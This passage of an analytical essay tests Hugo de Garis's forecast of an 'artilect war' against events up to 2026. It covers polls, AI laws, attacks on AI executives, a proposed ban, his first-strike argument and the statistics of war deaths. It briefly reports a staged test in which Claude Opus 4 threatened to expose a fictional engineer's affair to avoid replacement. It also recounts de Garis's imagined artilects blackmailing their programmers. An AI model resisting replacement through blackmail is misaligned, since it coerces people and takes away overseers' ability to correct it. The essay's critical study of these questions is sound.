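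Much of this unease is about everyday concerns such as jobs, not species dominance. Bloomberg reported that in March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, and that growing majorities feared for jobs and education. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. It also found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Energy costs are a common complaint. Cheaper electricity or secure jobs would satisfy many of these people, however intelligent the machines became.

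De Garis expected AI to employ so many people that voters would be afraid to stop it. By 2026, many voters worried instead that it would put them out of work.

Fear of extinction is less common than some other worries about AI. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74% were concerned about technology companies gaining too much power. In the institute's own survey, though, extinction and human enfeeblement were among the top reasons for not developing advanced AI. Responses depend partly on whether pollsters ask about AI in general or about machines that surpass people.

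### Advisory boards, laws and campaigns

De Garis expected governments to respond with advisory boards that would repeat the researchers' warnings while "pulling more punches". Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2025 both dropped "safety" from the names. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for 30 countries, appeared in January 2025 and came very close to what de Garis predicted. It covered loss of human control as one risk among many and noted that experts disagree about how likely it is.

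California in September 2025 and New York that December passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state limits how intelligent a machine may be.

In October 2025 a group of public figures signed a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories from Prince Harry to the former national security adviser Susan Rice. Requiring public support answers the Terran complaint about fairness, but requiring scientific agreement would not satisfy de Garis's Terrans, who think nobody could ever predict what an artilect will do.

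The breadth of that list fits poorly with de Garis's next step in the 2008 paper, in which Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs form rival political parties. No such parties have become important, and opposition to superintelligence crosses the existing party lines. Money in American politics is instead going into a dispute over regulation, and people who are building AI are helping to fund both sides. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign fund in 2025 to resist strict state rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards.

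### Threats and attacks

In the draft, the debate then turns violent. Terran groups sabotage companies, researchers get bodyguards, and fanatics assassinate company chiefs. The most serious real attack so far came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* that police found the suspect carrying a document about "our impending extinction". It allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, and Local News Matters reports that it listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder.

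If the allegations are true, his motive was the one de Garis predicted. Other cases fit the prediction less well. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees over a supposed theft. It reports a surge in threats but, as of July, only one serious attempt to harm anyone. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) covers threats against local officials in a dispute mostly about costs and land.

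Protest continued to escalate over the summer. In August police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A month later, vandals at an AI lab left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Companies have tightened security, as de Garis expected. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was also monitoring its opponents.

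But organised opponents of AI have not become the vigilantes he forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its forum but had no role in the group. Experts quoted in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, see another source of danger in telling people that AI is inevitable, as de Garis has done for decades, because it can make them desperate.

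### Machine incidents and a ban

De Garis thought the public would put up with clever machines until one did something terrible. His examples include a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots that run out of control, and a network of artilects that blackmails its programmers for better hardware. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small-scale version of the blackmail scenario. In a staged test, its model Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

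In the draft, a disastrous enough incident leads the United Nations to attempt a ban on machines above a safe level of intelligence. No such ban exists. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither can stop anyone from building AI. The absence of a ban doesn't refute de Garis, who thought that it might take a series of incidents to prompt one and that the reaction would depend on the damage.

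De Garis also worried that a ban would be hard to enforce if people could build artilects in their basements. For now the most capable models need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find easily, though persuading governments to close them would be harder.

### The countries that would refuse

De Garis expected Japan to resist a ban because it has few raw materials, would depend on selling robots, and would fear losing its lead to Korea or China. He was right about the motive, but the countries that matter most are the United States and China, the two he had named in his military argument. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other machines within two years, to offset China's larger numbers. When 156 countries backed a UN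 resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, the United States and Russia voted against it. Both governments were already reluctant to accept limits on weapons far less capable than artilects.

The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could accept this easily because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. A ban on more intelligent AI would require both to give up something they think they need.

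De Garis thought that the countries that refused to join the ban would eventually give way. They would carry on with the research, suffer more incidents of their own, and face pressure from abroad and from Terrans at home. Nearly every country would then join the ban, and the Cosmists would have nowhere on Earth to work openly.

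## How the division was to become a war that kills billions

De Garis described two ways for the war to start. In the 2001 draft, the ban drives the Cosmists into space, and the crisis comes when the Terrans find them. In the 2008 paper, the Cosmists are still on Earth when the Terrans seize power and begin killing them.

### The asteroid colony

De Garis expects an "artilect-witch-hunt" in the advanced countries once most of them have adopted the ban. Universities dismiss Cosmists, governments spy on their homes, and fanatics murder some of them. At first the Cosmists can move to countries without a ban, but he expects those countries to turn Terran too. They could found their own state on Earth, as the Zionists did in Israel, but he thinks the Terrans could easily destroy it with nuclear weapons. So the Cosmist leaders, who include some of the richest and cleverest people in the world,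 form a secret society and send a few hundred members to an asteroid.

The colonists pose as miners, or as a religious order that lives by mining, which would explain why nobody goes home. Recruiters secretly give candidates truth drugs to test their loyalty. The colonists build artilects in hidden rooms and develop weapons small enough to conceal, such as a brain-destroying "nano-plague" or microscopic robots that eat all the plants on Earth. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, the colonists reveal the weapons and threaten Earth in return.

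De Garis compares this to the balance of terror between the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison weakens his case, because that standoff lasted about 40 years and ended without a war between the two countries. He doesn't explain why this one would break down, and just writes, "Imagine now that a war does break out." In his scenario, billions of people on Earth die if the Cosmists win. If the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists tries again a few decades later, and he expects this to go on until the Cosmists succeed.

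The colony would also be hard to hide. A large AI data centre today can use a gigawatt of power, nearly all of which becomes heat. A main-belt asteroid two kilometres wide absorbs less than that from the Sun, so the colony's asteroid would look suspiciously warm to an infrared telescope. De Garis's reversible computers would solve this problem, but nobody can build them.

### The coup

In the 2008 paper, de Garis leaves out the asteroid. The Terrans take over a world government in a coup and begin a purge, planning to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have expected this and have their own weapons and armed forces, so they strike back at once.

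The two versions assume very different levels of public support for the Terrans. In the draft, most people side with the Terrans and every government has adopted Terran policies, so the Terrans would not need a coup. A coup makes more sense if the public is evenly split, as de Garis's lecture audiences were, but polls suggest that few people want superhuman machines built quickly. There is also no world government to seize, so the Terrans would have to take power in several nuclear-armed countries at about the same time.

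In both versions, the Terrans set out to kill the Cosmists, not billions of people, and de Garis thinks they would accept "a few million" deaths to save the rest of humanity. The deaths reach the billions only if the Cosmists are strong enough to hit back.

### The first-strike argument

De Garis's reason for expecting the Terrans to attack has four premises:

1. Artilects might exterminate humanity, and nobody can prove that they won't.
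2. The only way to remove the risk is to stop the people who would build them.
3. If the Terrans wait too long, the artilects and Cyborgs will be too powerful to stop.
4. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they will arm themselves in advance.

De Garis concludes that the Terrans will strike first and that the Cosmists will be ready for them. In his February 2001 essay, he wrote that the logic was "so relentless" that he could see no way out of the war.

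Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, objected that de Garis and similar writers tend to confuse what is possible with what is inevitable. Whitby argued that machines wouldn't automatically want power over people, and that intelligence wouldn't be enough to win it, since the most intelligent people don't rule human societies. De Garis had an answer to this in the draft, in his reply to readers who expected people and artilects to live in harmony. He argued that the Terrans need only think that nobody can rule out extermination, not that it is inevitable. They would rather fight the Cosmists, whom they have at least an even chance of beating, than artilects, against whom they have none.

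That explains why people might be afraid, but it doesn't justify a war regardless of the death toll. Suppose there are 10 billion people in the world and the Terrans count only the lives of people already born. A purge that killed five million would save more lives than it took, on average, if artilects had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing everyone. A war that killed five billion would do so only if the chance were above one in two and the war removed the danger for good. De Garis wrote in the draft that the chance of extermination "may be remote". Terrans who also counted future generations might accept a war even if the chance were much lower, but they would still have to believe that it would work.

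De Garis expects new Cosmists to replace the dead ones and eventually succeed, so killing the builders would only delay the first artilect. The Terrans could delay it with far fewer deaths by seizing or destroying the computers, as long as building an artilect took a large data centre and couldn't be done in a basement.

The premise about delay is more convincing. If machines can redesign themselves, there may be a point after which nobody can stop them. But the Terrans would have to know roughly when it was coming. If they attacked early, they would be asking the public to support mass murder over machines that still seemed harmless, but they might be too late if they waited for clear evidence of danger.

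If the Cosmists arm themselves, the Terrans have a reason to attack quickly, before the Cosmists are ready, but an early attack on a weak enemy wouldn't kill billions. Once the Cosmists can kill billions, the Terrans have a very strong reason not to attack. De Garis's forecast requires the Terrans to wait until the Cosmists are strong and then attack anyway. They might do this if they thought artilects were about to appear and would almost certainly kill everyone, which is a much stronger belief than the one he starts from.

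### A slow climb and a leaky ban

De Garis thought the public would need only five to ten years to react once household machines showed real intelligence. The Cosmists would need much longer, because they would have to found a colony, supply it, and invent weapons better than any on Earth. He expected their work on artilects to take "many years" after that. If machines overtake people within the next few years, as some forecasters now expect, the Cosmists won't have time to build an army or settle an asteroid. De Garis accepted that a fast enough take-off would make the whole debate irrelevant. A slower one would give the Cosmists time to arm, but would also let governments inspect laboratories, negotiate and find out how dangerous the machines are.

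For the war to happen, the ban must be strict enough to drive the Cosmists off Earth, yet so poorly enforced that hundreds of well-known scientists and industrialists can disappear into space with their equipment. If the ban works, nobody builds artilects and the Terrans have no reason to fight, and if governments never pass one, the Cosmists have no reason to leave.

The Cosmists must also be able to match the armed forces of whole countries. De Garis contradicts himself about this. He says they couldn't escape into deep space, because billions of Terrans have far more brainpower than a small colony and would eventually design a missile to catch them. But he also expects a few hundred colonists to invent weapons superior to anything those billions have. He could reply that destruction is easier than defence, and that a small group might make a plague that billions couldn't stop. But if a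 few hundred fanatics could do that, artilects would be only one of many causes that might lead someone to use it.

In the draft, de Garis listed eight ways the war might be avoided and judged each "not very probable", though his comments on some were more favourable. He called it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people would get used to artilects, which would then leave the planet. He rejected this outcome because he believed the Terrans would never tolerate the risk, but that was the claim he needed to prove. He also thought the Cosmists might escape and build artilects that left the solar system, and wrote that this scenario "might just be the one that happens in reality".

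### Would people fight over artilects?

The Cosmists would be far better armed if they controlled a major country. De Garis expected every country to turn Terran in the end, but the United States and China are both still developing AI and have nuclear weapons. A war between them could easily involve AI, but it would also be about territory, trade and national power.

Ben Goertzel raised this objection early, in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on his website. He doubted that there would be another world war, but expected that if there was one, it would be about "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". He agreed that the dispute between AI's supporters and opponents would matter a great deal this century, but thought it would become mixed up with more familiar conflicts.

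De Garis thinks the stakes would be higher than in any previous war. He argues in the 2008 paper that recent wars were about the survival of countries, but this one would be about the survival of the species, so people would feel more strongly about it. High stakes don't always lead to war, however. During the Cold War, millions believed that nuclear weapons could end civilisation. They marched, voted and camped outside military bases, but they didn't go to war against the people who built the bombs, and the governments that had the power to fight were more worried about each other.

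The two men debated the war as part of Future Day 2026, with Adam Ford as moderator. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, the questions were whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. De Garis spoke first and Goertzel replied. After further discussion, Ford asked what would motivate an AI to act morally. De Garis then discussed what happens when AI becomes extremely powerful, and Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people or compassionate.

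Goertzel's question challenges the basis of the first-strike argument, because people who expected artilects to be compassionate would have no reason to kill the builders. In the draft, de Garis had called such hopes naive because they depend on trusting a machine that people can't predict. The debate also covered different ways of building general AI, including copying the brain and combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. De Garis based much of the Terran case on evolved circuits that nobody could understand. That part of the case would be weaker if engineers could build powerful machines whose reasoning people could check.

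### Science fiction and religion

Other critics dismissed outright the idea of machines taking over. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, collected arguments against it and was surprised that so many well-educated people took such "silly" ideas seriously. De Garis expected this reaction. In the draft he tells readers that they may find his scenarios better suited to a Hollywood science fiction film, then says he has helped found a company to make one. He defends the film as the best way to warn people who will never read the book.

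Intelligent machines are harder to call silly now that AI systems are solving famous mathematical problems, though this doesn't show that machines will take over. The secret asteroid colony still sounds like science fiction. But even if Malcolm was right about the machines, people could fight a war because they wrongly believed artilects would exterminate them.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took the ideas more seriously but traced them to early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of that belief in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so that they could live there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) counted de Garis's book among those that support this outlook, though he considered the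 roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil the outlook's main authors.

Much of this fits de Garis. He despises the shortness of human life, wants a religion compatible with science, and suggests that the laws of physics may make the rise of artilects inevitable. But believers in an apocalypse expect to be saved, while his Cosmists may be killed by the gods they build. Only the Cyborgs hope to be transformed. De Garis also sympathises with both sides of the final battle and dreads it.

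Geraci's religious reading helps explain why de Garis was so sure of the ending when he had so little to say about how the war would start. De Garis would hardly object to the word "religion", since he uses it himself. The religious pattern does not make his forecast false, and Geraci is more concerned with how such beliefs shape public debate than with whether the predictions are accurate.

### The gigadeath graph

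De Garis based his death toll on a graph of major wars. In the 2008 version, he gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extends the curve to "billions" for a war late in this century. He doesn't show a calculation, but one is easy to reconstruct.

If deaths in major wars grew exponentially from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, they doubled about every 21 years. By 2090 they would reach 75 million × 75^(145/130), or about 9 billion. The UN expects the world to have about 10 billion people then, so the war would kill nearly everyone. On the same curve, a major war in 2026 would already be a gigadeath war, killing about 1.1 billion people.

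The answer changes enormously with the choice of wars and the shape of the curve:

| Assumption | Major war in 2026 | Major war in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's figures, with 75 million for the Second World War | 1.1 billion | 9 billion |
| The same, with 50 million | 570 million | 4 billion |
| The same, with 100 million | 1.8 billion | 17 billion, more than the expected population |
| 5 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 75 million for the Second World War | 400 million | 1.5 billion |
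| Taiping Rebellion (20 million in 1864) to the Second World War (75 million) | 280 million | 800 million |
| De Garis's figures (1 million and 75 million), with a straight line | 120 million | 160 million |
| Same share of world population as the Second World War | 270 million | 330 million |

His figure for the Napoleonic Wars is low. Historians usually estimate 3 to 6 million deaths, and starting from that higher figure makes the curve much flatter. He also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that probably killed at least 20 million people, as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. If the curve starts there, it doesn't reach a billion even by 2090.

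Population growth accounts for some of the increase. The world had about 1 billion people in 1815 and 2.3 billion in 1945. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, while a war that killed 3 billion people in 2090 would kill about 30%.

The line on the graph is bound to rise if a war has to break the record for deaths to count as major. That weakens the reply De Garis would probably make, that later and smaller wars don't belong on the graph because they weren't major.

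De Garis sometimes extrapolated instead from political deaths in the whole of the 20th century, including purges and genocides. He put the total at about 200 million in the February 2001 essay and had raised it to about 300 million by 2008. We can't infer from either total how many people one war might kill.

### What the statistics of war can tell us

Researchers who study the death tolls of wars find that most wars are fairly small and a few are enormous, in a pattern close to a power law rather than a smooth curve through time. In a power law, the share of wars reaching a given size that go on to become ten times larger is the same at every size. Published estimates suggest that this share is about a quarter.

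*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by Aaron Clauset, finds that this pattern holds for interstate wars that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. The record from 1823 to 2003 fits well with a model in which the underlying risk of war is constant. Clauset estimates that the absence of a great war since 1945 would have to continue for nearly another century before anyone could tell it from luck.

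Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 2,000 years of wars. The largest wars are so rare that the historical record may underrepresent them, which would make a simple average of past deaths too low. They corrected for this with a method that allows for extremely large wars but caps deaths at the world's population. Their estimate of the true average was considerably higher than the recorded one. They found no trend in the time between large wars. A later version of the work, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), describes these gaps as "memoryless", which means that a long peace makes the next war neither more nor less likely.

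The political scientist Bear Braumoeller comes closest to supporting de Garis's rising trend in war deaths. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that he could find no downward trend in the deadliness of war over the last 200 years, and that "if anything, the opposite is true". But this is a much weaker claim than that deaths double every 21 years. He also stressed the role of chance, and calculated that any given war had about a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War.

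De Garis calls gigadeath the "characteristic" number of deaths in a major war late this century, but a power law has no characteristic size. On the one-in-four figure, a war that had already killed 75 million people would have about a one in five chance of going on to kill a billion. This estimate is uncertain, because other curves fit the record about as well and some make the largest wars much rarer. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, doesn't rule out such a war either. In a passage quoted in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, he calls a war that kills 100 million people extremely unlikely and one that kills a billion even less likely, but "not astronomically unlikely".

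### What weapons could do

De Garis's claim that a war could kill billions doesn't depend on the graph. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The estimate depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which is disputed, but the weapons already exist, unlike de Garis's brain-destroying plagues and plant-eating robots.

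Newer weapons do not always kill more people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How bad could a war get* points out that a weapon twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the explosive force to destroy its target. The total explosive power of the American nuclear arsenal peaked in about 1960 and then fell, partly because missiles became more accurate. The commenter argues that changes like this make models of past wars irrelevant, which would undermine de Garis's graph as well as the power laws. Future armies might use precise weapons to spare civilians, or to hunt down a particular group, as the Terrans would want to do to the Cosmists.
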